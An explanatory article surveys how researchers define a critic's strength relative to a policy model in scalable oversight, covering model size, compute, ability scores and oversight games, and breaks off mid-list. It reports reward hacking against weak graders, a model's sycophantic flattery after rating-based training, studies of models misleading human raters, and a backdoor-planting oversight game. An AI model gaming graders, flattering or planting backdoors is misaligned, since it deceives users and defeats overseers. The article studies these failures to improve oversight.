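# What "Weaker" and "Stronger" Mean When One AI Model Criticises Another

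## What is being compared, and why the comparison needs a definition

Assisted evaluation means grading one AI model's answers with help from another. The model being graded is the policy. The helper, or critic, reads an answer and writes down what is wrong with it. A judge, either a person or another model, then gives the verdict or score. The aim is to let people supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check on their own. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines it as supervising systems that could outperform people at most of the skills a task needs.

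Researchers routinely describe a critic as weaker or stronger than the model it criticises, but they mean different things by it. Some compare the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Others compare training compute, general ability scores, accuracy on the task, or skill at finding errors. The choice matters because scalable oversight depends on a weaker overseer being able to check a stronger model. An experiment with a "weak" critic supports scalable oversight only for the kind of weakness that critic had.

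### How training on ratings goes wrong

Developers train chatbots partly on ratings. In the process that OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes, the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer rates them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The ratings can come from people, from a reward model that imitates people's ratings, or from a language model that grades the responses. When the ratings come from people, directly or through a reward model, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

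The update depends only on the score. If a rater misses an error, the wrong answer scores as high as a right one, and the policy becomes more likely to write similar answers. Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the rewards for GPT-4o. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively, and OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days. The company thinks the clicks probably favoured agreeable answers, though it also blames the combined effect of several other changes.

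Experiments on the same effect vary in quality. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave people three minutes to check a model's answer about a long story. The raters accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 70.2% after it. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that the training software had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model had not seen the stories. When they used full stories and a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the cheating disappeared. They did not repeat the trial with human raters, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but their findings make the size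 of the original effect unreliable.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a language-model grader that marked each answer against a checklist of criteria. The grader was either weak (GPT-4o-mini) or much more accurate (GPT-OSS-120B), and three frontier models then re-marked the answers. With the weak grader, the reward climbed steeply while the frontier models' scores levelled off. Among medical criteria for which the trained model had just begun to earn credit, the share that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65% over training. With the better grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The frontier models can also be wrong, but they agreed with human experts about as well as human experts agree with one another.

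One remedy is to give the rater a critic. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model summarises a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game. People given such critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people without them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to computer code. Its human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each answer, but caught fewer planted bugs than the critic models did. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist. A reviewer working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports.

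Both results are old by the standards of the field. By late 2025, OpenAI was using a critic in its ordinary work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that reviews every proposed code change there, and reports that code authors make changes in response to 52.7% of its comments.

### Three parties and three gaps

The critic, the policy and the judge can differ in strength in three ways. The capability gap proper is between critic and policy, and it affects whether the critic can find the flaws at all. The gap between judge and policy affects how much help the judge needs. The gap between critic and judge is easy to overlook, but it determines whether the critic can tell the judge anything the judge could not have worked out alone.

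Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that this last gap predicted whether a critic helped the judge. They tested five pairs of models on coding and logic puzzles, with the more capable model of each pair as both policy and critic and the other as judge. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs and had no effect in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge's raw ability did not predict the result.

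The judge also had to check what the critic wrote. In one of the failing pairs, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of the reviewed cases without a critic and 16–31% with one. In both failing pairs the critic had no advantage and the judge stopped checking, so the experiment cannot show which of these caused the failure. The paper calls its rule a hypothesis because it tested only five pairs. Human judges have a similar weakness. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check facts with an AI assistant and found that they relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, confidence and explanation. Showing them only search results and quoted evidence worked better.

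In some experiments the critique goes straight to the policy, with no judge in between. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, where the policy revised its answer after reading the critique. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the critic, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 40.0% and the policy, Qwen3-8B, solved 71.7%. With the weaker model's critiques, the policy solved 75.0%, a gain of two problems. The comparison run had no revision step, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt itself. A test of instruction-following with another pair of models also suggests this. Given sixteen tries per task, the policy succeeded at least once on 77.8% of tasks without critiques and on 90.8% with them. It still reached 88.0% when the researchers chose, where they could, critiques that had turned a right answer wrong.

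| Study | Policy | Critic | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese and colleagues | ChatGPT | CriticGPT, from the same starting checkpoint | Human contractors |
| Elasky and colleagues, one pair of five | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B |
| Jin and colleagues, mathematics test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | None: the policy revises and an answer key scores it |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B |

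Like the bottom row, many of the experiments that bear on weakness and strength have no critic in the strict sense. They study judges that only accept or reject, or supervisors whose labels serve as training data, as in the supervisor–student experiments of Burns and colleagues. These experiments are still relevant because a critic also needs to tell right answers from wrong ones for most of its work. But skill at judging is an imperfect guide to skill at criticism. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models detect that an answer is flawed with how well they state the flaw, and found no clear sign that stating catches up with detecting as models grow. A model's record as a judge may therefore overstate its ability as a critic. It may also understate it, because a critic can be useful without reaching a correct verdict, for instance by telling the policy to check a boundary case.

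### Two ways to be wrong

An overseer (the critic, the judge, or the two together) can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one, and a single accuracy figure mixes the two mistakes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, keep them apart with a pair of rates. Write $V=1$ when the overseer accepts an answer and $V=0$ when it rejects it. Then

$$\text{true positive rate} = \Pr[V=1 \mid \text{answer correct}], \qquad \text{true negative rate} = \Pr[V=0 \mid \text{answer wrong}].$$

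The average of the two is the balanced accuracy.

Suppose a policy answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly. Overseer A accepts 76 of the correct answers and rejects 8 of the 20 wrong ones, so its true positive rate is 95% and its true negative rate is 40%. Overseer B accepts 64 of the correct answers and rejects 18 of the wrong ones, so its rates are 80% and 90%. A is slightly more accurate overall, with 84 right verdicts to B's 82, but it is a far worse source of reward because it would reward 12 wrong answers and B would reward only 2. If the policy instead got only 50 of the 100 questions right and both overseers kept the same true positive and true negative rates, A's overall accuracy would fall to 67.5% and B's would rise to 85%.

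For training, the true negative rate usually matters more. Elasky and colleagues give the reason: accepting a wrong answer teaches the policy that flawed reasoning pays, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. It is also where model graders tend to fail. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty graders in training, concludes that they err mostly by accepting. On science questions, for example, Mahmoud and colleagues found that 19.8% of GPT-4o-mini's marks were wrongful acceptances and 4.4% wrongful rejections. (These are shares of all its marks. Turning them into true positive and true negative rates would require knowing how many criteria the answers really met.)

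Priorities change when people have to read a critic's output. Engineers ignore a code reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so Trębacz and colleagues accepted some missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, and they advise against using one reviewer for both training and deployment. They could also change the same model's balance between missed bugs and false alarms by changing its instructions. How well a critic finds errors therefore depends partly on its instructions.

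The true negative rate also depends on the policy, so it is incomplete without the policy's name. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models on each other's answers and found that as the policy became stronger, the true negative rate dropped substantially while the true positive rate rose only a little, since stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot.

### Four jobs for a definition

In this literature, researchers adopt a definition of strength when they design a study, but hardly anyone argues for one. Whether a definition is good depends on what it is used for, and the four uses have different requirements.

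The least demanding use of "weaker" and "stronger" is to put two models in order. This is easy for the mathematics pair of Jin and colleagues, because the critic has both fewer parameters and lower solving accuracy. Even a clear order can have exceptions. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, an AI rater was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences (of 1,918) where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of the human raters 71.3%, so relying on the "stronger" rater for every sentence would have reduced accuracy on those 280.

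A definition may also have to supply a variable that an experimenter can change without changing everything else. Mahmoud and colleagues did this with the size of the policy, using models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters from one family. Under the weak medical grader, the share of wrongly credited criteria started near 39% and rose by about 25 points at each size. Switching the grader made a large difference, but the two graders differ in many respects besides accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that a better grader helps, but not which of its properties are responsible.

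It is harder to find a definition that predicts whether oversight will work. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, two of the pairs worked on the same coding problems. The policy's solving accuracy exceeded the judge's by 8.5 percentage points in one pair and 8.7 in the other. The critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 14 points in the first pair, depending on the prompt, but by a statistically insignificant 1.4 points in the second. Solving accuracy ranked the models correctly within each pair, but the size of the gap didn't predict where the critic would help more. The difference between critic and judge in classifying answers did distinguish the pairs. However, measuring it requires answers already known to be right or wrong, which people lack on the tasks where they most need oversight. It is also so close to the outcome itself that its success as a predictor is not very surprising.

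The most ambitious use of the comparison is to extrapolate to policies stronger than any yet tested. This requires knowing how far apart two models are, not just which is ahead, on a scale that stays meaningful beyond the range of the data. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) attempts this by modelling the probability of successful oversight as a function of the two sides' general ability, measured on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. At a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate was 51.7% in a debate game and 9.4% in a game called Wargames. Solving accuracy is poorly suited to extrapolation because it stops at 100%, so a policy that already solves every problem in a test can improve without its score changing. Parameter counts have no such ceiling, but that alone does not make them predictive.

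### An invented pair

In this invented example, the measures rank two models differently. The policy has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). The critic has 30 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training compute grows roughly with parameters multiplied by tokens, so the critic took about 3.2 times as much compute to train. The policy solves 80% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and the critic solves 65%. Researchers then show each model 400 short programs, 200 of which contain one planted bug each. The critic finds 140 of the bugs and the policy finds 90. Each model wrongly flags 20 of the clean programs, so the critic finds more bugs without raising more false alarms.

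This mixture occurs in practice. McAleese and colleagues built their critic and ChatGPT from the same checkpoint and gave the critic less fine-tuning compute. They estimated, using what they call a naive extrapolation, that a model trained the way ChatGPT was would have needed about 30 times the pre-training compute to match the critic at catching planted bugs.

Suppose the invented policy writes programs for engineering calculations, and the critic reviews them for a human judge. The critic is weaker than the policy by parameters and mathematics, but stronger by training compute and bug-finding. A team could publish the pair under either description without misstating a number. The bug test looks like the most relevant of the four measures, since finding bugs is the critic's task here, but the planted bugs may have been slips in ordinary code, while the error in an engineering calculation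 may lie in the mathematics, so it is still unclear which model is stronger.

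## Strength as model size and training compute

Researchers who want a weak overseer often use a model smaller than the policy. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) treats size and ability as the same thing. Its central question is whether a "smaller (less capable)" model can supervise a "larger (more capable)" one. OpenAI doesn't argue for this assumption, but there is a good case for it.

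Developers know both the parameter count and the training compute before they run any test. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, point out that the compute budget often comes first, because a developer knows how many processors it has and for how long. Neither number depends on the task, so nobody can make the gap between critic and policy look wider by picking a convenient benchmark. Both numbers also vary widely. A table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) runs from $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ training operations to $2.5 \times 10^{24}$, a factor of more than 700,000, so an experimenter can widen the gap step by step and look for a trend.

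### Counting operations

When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass costs about two operations per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much. That makes six operations per parameter per token, the figure that *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) introduced for training compute $C$, with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens:

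$$C \approx 6ND.$$

The formula leaves out some of the computation in attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, but the omitted part is usually small. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it was about 2% of the pretraining total. Researchers also disagree about whether $N$ should include the embedding, the table that turns tokens into numbers. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that leaving it out can bias estimates for small models. Neither issue matters much when two models differ by a factor of ten.

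Parameter count and compute can rank the same two models differently. Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues' model, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Llama 3 8B, the smallest model in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations. It is roughly a ninth of Chinchilla's size but took over a fifth more compute to train. On MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5% and Llama 3 8B scored 69.4%. The Llama score comes from a fine-tuned version, so the comparison is loose, but compute looks like the better guide to strength here.

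Compute has blind spots of its own. Hoffmann and colleagues gave Chinchilla the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size, trained on about four times as much text, and beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. Parameter count puts these two in the wrong order, and compute cannot separate them at all. The reason is visible in the equation that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token:

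$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

No model's loss can fall below $E$. One of the other two terms shrinks as the model gets more parameters, and the other shrinks as it gets more training text, so a shortage of either raises the loss. Compute predicts the loss well only if developers divide it between parameters and tokens in a similar way, which they don't. Meta deliberately trained its smaller models for much longer than the most efficient division would suggest, because small models cost less to run.

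### A gap of seven orders of magnitude

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) reports the main experiment built on this definition, though its models are now far behind the frontier. The experiment used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of ten million. The models shared a general architecture and a pretraining dataset, so they differed mainly in scale. A small model stood in for a human supervising a more capable system, and it supplied labels but wrote no critiques.

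For each task, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and then had it label fresh examples, with whatever mistakes it made. They fine-tuned the large model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the ceiling it could reach with perfect supervision. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

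$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%. The student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 60%. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0%, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 100%.

The measure becomes unstable when the supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling. If the supervisor scores 78%, the student 79% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 50%, but an error of one point in the student's score would move it to 0 or 100%. An error of that size is ordinary on a test of 2,000 questions. The same error would move the PGR by only five points in the earlier example. The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B as supervisor and Llama 3 8B as student. It dropped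 four of its 25 datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect on them, which left almost no gap to measure. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 of the others.

PGR can also fall while the student's gain rises. In a side experiment on image recognition, Burns and colleagues used one supervisor, with 56.6% accuracy, to train two students. The student built on ResNet-50 reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 58%. The student built on ViT-B/8 reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 42%, though it gained almost twice as many points. Interpreting a trend in PGR therefore requires the raw accuracies too.

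In the main experiment, the trend depended on the task. Burns and colleagues turned 22 language datasets into yes-or-no questions, and on these the PGR rose with the size of both the student and the supervisor. It stayed above 20% even across very wide gaps between the two models and was often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the best move, the PGR for a given supervisor fell as the student grew. It could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size, but was near zero with the smallest supervisors. The changing ceiling doesn't fully explain the fall, because the students' accuracy also levelled off and may even have dropped. In reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, the PGR was usually around 10% and almost never passed 20%, even when the gap in compute was fairly small.

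As the compute gap between the two models widened, recovery improved on language questions but worsened on chess. Reward modelling, the closest of the three tasks to a judge's work, gave poor results at nearly every gap. Nobody could have predicted these results from the two models' compute alone, which makes compute an awkward definition of strength.

The training method also matters. Burns and colleagues tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's. On the language tasks, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between supervisor and student, but it lowered performance on some datasets.

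In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported tests in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as student. On a task of predicting chat preferences, two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 with the same two models. So recovery can be low or nearly complete for the same gap in size, depending on the method. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) adds that the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but produced no significant gain when the researchers tried it on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers chose the Qwen pair by test results as well as size, because they wanted a small model that beat chance and a large one that clearly outperformed it.

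### What the counts leave out

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is often larger. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) credits this method for small models that beat larger ones of the previous generation. Meta likewise used its 405-billion-parameter flagship to improve the smaller Llama 3 models. Neither the student's parameter count nor its $6ND$ compute estimate reflects what the teacher contributed. Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would not reliably fix this, because a bigger teacher is not always better. In one test in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), students did better with a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher than with an 8-billion-parameter one.

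A mixture-of-experts model has two sizes, its total parameter count and its active parameter count, because it sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of parameters, called experts. GPT-OSS-20B, which Elasky and colleagues used as a judge, has 21 billion parameters in total but only 3.6 billion active for any one token, according to *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026). By total count it is one and a half times the size of an ordinary model with 14 billion parameters, but by active count it is about a quarter of the size. It makes sense to calculate training compute from the active count, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* does. However, the active count can vary within one model. *Stepped MoE* (2026) describes a single trained model that can run with either 1 billion or 3 billion active parameters, so a critic built on it would not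 have a single active size.

Training recipes differ in quality too. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), AI agents trained small language models. The five best runs were the five that used the most compute, but compute was a poor guide to their order. The run that used the most did comparatively badly among them, perhaps because the agent chose a less effective optimiser (the rule for updating parameters) and fixed the model's size before running any benchmarks.

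A model trained with much more compute may not score higher on a particular test. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compared small models trained with between $6 \times 10^{18}$ and $10^{20}$ operations. Accuracy rose with compute on most benchmarks, but it stayed at chance level on WinoGrande and fell on BoolQ, one of the 22 language datasets that Burns and colleagues used.

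Post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text, can also change a model's abilities without changing its size. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, for several Qwen3 models. The original 4-billion-parameter model scored 41.7% and the 8-billion-parameter model 39.3%. A later release of the 4-billion-parameter model scored 62.0%. If a team using the original 4-billion-parameter model as its critic switched to the later release, the capability gap measured in parameters would stay the same, but the critic's GPQA score would rise by about 20 points.

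Outsiders often can't compare models by size or training compute, because the companies behind the leading closed models rarely publish their sizes. To place its own pair of models on Burns and colleagues' graphs, EleutherAI had to guess that GPT-4 has around 2 trillion parameters and assume that compute grows with the square of the parameter count. A company choosing a critic for its own policy can use these measures more easily, since it knows both numbers. They are harder to apply to human judges, who have no parameter count or training compute to compare with a model's.

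### Adjusting compute for progress

One reply to several of these objections is to adjust compute for improvements in training. If a new training method reaches the same result with a third of the operations, a model trained that way with $10^{24}$ operations is counted as if it had used $3 \times 10^{24}$. McAleese and colleagues made a correction of this kind for one skill when they estimated how much extra compute ChatGPT would have needed to match their critic.

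A single correction probably won't fit all skills. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated a ceiling, the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. On four benchmarks, the ceiling fitted to models from one period still held for models from the next. On difficult mathematics problems, the ceiling kept rising.

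They also estimated that, between the earliest and latest models in their data, the ceiling for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the mathematics problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The MMLU-Pro ceiling was fairly stable at a given level of compute, so much of its rise at a fixed size probably came from training on more text. A correction for algorithmic progress that suited mathematics would therefore be far too large for knowledge questions. Researchers could fit a separate correction to each task, but they would have to estimate it from test scores. The measure would then depend on the choice of benchmark, and its independence from that choice was one of its main attractions.

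A particular critic may also perform below the ceiling. Zhang and colleagues found that models with similar compute varied a lot, and that before post-training a model with more compute often scored below one with less. When they used compute to predict the ceiling for later models, their error was only about a fifth lower than with a flat line that ignored compute. They conclude that compute is a better guide to a model's potential than to its performance before post-training. Potential may be the right measure for a developer planning next year's critic, but someone deciding whether to trust an existing critic needs to know how it actually performs.

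### Staying within one family

A more modest approach is to compare models only within one family, where architecture, data and training recipe are as similar as possible. Burns and colleagues did this with the GPT-4 family. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The judges picked the better of two answers on three of the datasets and graded single answers on a three-level scale on Judge's Verdict.

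| Dataset | Examples | Accuracy, 1.7 billion | Accuracy, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (deliberately misleading pairs) | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| PandaLM (general pairs) | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Chatbot Arena sample (human preferences) | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| Judge's Verdict (technical answers) | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% |

Yang and colleagues tested each step up in size on the three datasets with paired answers. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found reliable gains only between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on LLMBar and the Arena sample. On LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. The smallest judge did slightly worse than chance there and changed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, so the gain mostly shows that a very poor judge can become a usable one.

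Despite this result, size may still matter above 4 billion parameters. The audit compared only neighbouring sizes, and the further six-point gain in LLMBar accuracy between 4 and 32 billion could well be real. The fall on Judge's Verdict could be chance, since it has only 200 examples. Qwen3 is also not a clean test of size, because its developers made the smaller models by distillation. But on PandaLM, which has almost 900 examples, a judge nearly nineteen times as large as another was no more accurate. If parameter count were a good measure of a judge's strength, it should have worked in this sort of comparison.

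Newer releases did no better than larger models. Yang and colleagues also tried four successive versions of the MiniMax M2 model, and no step from one version to the next gave a significant gain on any of the three datasets. They saw bigger changes when they had two judges debate. Pairing the smallest Qwen3 with GLM-5.1, a much stronger model, made the final verdicts 31.7 points more accurate than the first-round verdicts. However, their software counted any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and did not record how often this happened, so some of the improvement may be an artefact.

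### Thinking time

A critic uses compute in training and again each time it reads an answer and writes about it. Reading and writing take about two operations per parameter per token, because there is no backward pass. An 8-billion-parameter critic that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning uses about $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ operations, slightly more than a 70-billion-parameter critic that writes 1,000 tokens. Under a definition of strength based only on training compute or size, a critic is equally strong whether it answers immediately or reasons for an hour first.

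Thinking time is hard to add to the definition because it doesn't always improve accuracy by the same amount. When Yang and colleagues took the majority of five verdicts from the smallest Qwen3 judge on LLMBar, accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the judge kept making the same mistakes. Five verdicts from that model use about twice as much compute as one verdict of the same length from the 4-billion-parameter model, which was right 61.7% of the time.

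*There Is No Free Loop* (2026) tested another way to use extra compute, running text through some of a trained model's layers more than once. At 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters, the ordinary model outperformed the looped one without using more compute when it had a rule governing how long it reasoned before answering. When both versions of the 0.8-billion-parameter model used the rule, the looped version led again, but only on one of two mathematics tests.

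Researchers therefore have to report thinking time alongside size, including how the critic used it. This matters even within a single model family. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a reasoning stage, so a small critic that reasons and a large policy that doesn't may be much closer in ability than a reader would guess from their names.

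## Strength as a general ability score

Suppose a company wants to know whether a Google model is strong enough to criticise answers from an OpenAI model. It doesn't know either model's size, and the developers trained them on different data. But both models have results on many tests, and a general ability score combines such results into one number.

A general ability score works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gathered 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and gave each model a single ability number. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their predictions explained about 81% of the variation in scores on average. The ranking of models also seems fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks. *Messier* (2026) fitted one ability number per model to a different mix of benchmarks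 that test models as agents, and its ranking agreed well with the ranking from Ho and colleagues' method.

A general score is also a natural choice when nobody knows in advance which errors the critic will have to find. For example, a team picking a critic for a chatbot can't test it on every subject users will bring up.

### Ratings from wins and losses

The Elo system needs only a record of who beat whom. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, people compare two models' replies to the same prompt and vote for the one they prefer. If model A has rating $R_A$ and model B has rating $R_B$, the expected chance that A wins is

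$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. Every 400 points of difference multiplies the higher-rated model's odds by ten, so a model 400 points behind should win once for every ten losses, or 9.1% of the time. A model 200 points behind should win 24% of the time. Researchers choose the ratings whose predicted win rates best match the recorded ones.

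Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would not change them. The system also gives each model a single number, so it can't represent three models that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, replaces the opponent with a question. In its simplest form, the Rasch model that *Messier* uses, model $m$ has ability $\theta_m$, task $t$ has difficulty $\beta_t$, and the chance of success is

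$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta_t - \theta_m}}.$$

This is the Elo curve in different units: 400 Elo points correspond to about 2.3 units here.

The fitting procedure estimates the abilities and difficulties together, so researchers can compare two models that never took the same test. Raw scores are not enough for this, because a model that scores 60% on a hard test may be more able than one that scores 90% on an easy test. The procedure uses the results of models that took both tests to estimate how much harder one is than the other.

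Ho and colleagues work with whole benchmarks instead of single questions. They write the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ controls how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

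Their estimates put GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65. WinoGrande, an easy benchmark, has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so the formula predicts scores of 85% and 93%. On a hypothetical harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, it predicts 28% and 93%. The same gap in ability produces a difference of 8 percentage points on WinoGrande and about 65 on the harder benchmark. Ability scores therefore have an advantage over raw accuracy for measuring how far apart a critic and a policy are, because the gap in accuracy depends on the benchmark.

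The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every slope would leave the predictions unchanged, which is why Ho and colleagues had to fix WinoGrande's values by hand. The research group Epoch AI applies the method to continuously updated data in its Epoch Capabilities Index. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. A critic and a policy 20 points apart therefore differ as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 do.

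Ho and colleagues also suggest expressing the gaps between models' scores as time. In their data, the best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and the top ten were within about 0.2 units of one another. At that pace, 0.2 units is roughly four months of progress.

The scale needs tests that the best models still fail. Ho and colleagues' hardest benchmarks, among them FrontierMath Tier 4, were well beyond the models of late 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of that tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Combining benchmarks lets the scale measure a wider range of ability than any single one can, but it still needs harder ones as models improve. A new benchmark's difficulty is hard to estimate while nearly every model scores close to zero, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates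 it in such cases.

### Time horizons

The evaluation organisation METR measures ability in a familiar unit, time. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) treats this as a form of item response theory that ties ability to an outside quantity, much as the Lexile system does for reading. If a critic has a horizon of two hours and a policy has one of sixteen, the policy can handle tasks eight times as long at the same success rate.

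Ho and colleagues checked whether their ability numbers predict time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that METR had measured and tested it on the rest. Ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. In their conversion, an extra 0.55 units of ability corresponds to a horizon about 7.6 times as long.

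That is good evidence that the general score measures something beyond the tests used to compute it. But the models came out over several years, and newer ones were usually better at everything, which would produce a high correlation by itself. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence about two models released around the same time, as a critic and its policy often are.

Using time horizons means giving up some breadth. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* points out that Epoch's index can combine many kinds of benchmark because it doesn't tie ability to an interpretable unit. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and critics have questioned whether the measure carries over to other fields. The horizon is also based on how long a person takes to do a task, which is a problem for oversight because checking someone else's work may take far less time, or occasionally more.

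The measure is also hard to keep up to date. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (November 2026) that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

### From general ability to oversight

A general score ranks the critic and the policy, but it doesn't say how well one can oversee the other. The most direct attempt to connect the two is the study by Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop another model from getting away with something:

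- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the hidden Mafia member among them.
- In Debate, a judge reads an argument between two models and picks the right answer.
- In Backdoor Code, an overseer inspects programs for a fault that the other model may have planted.
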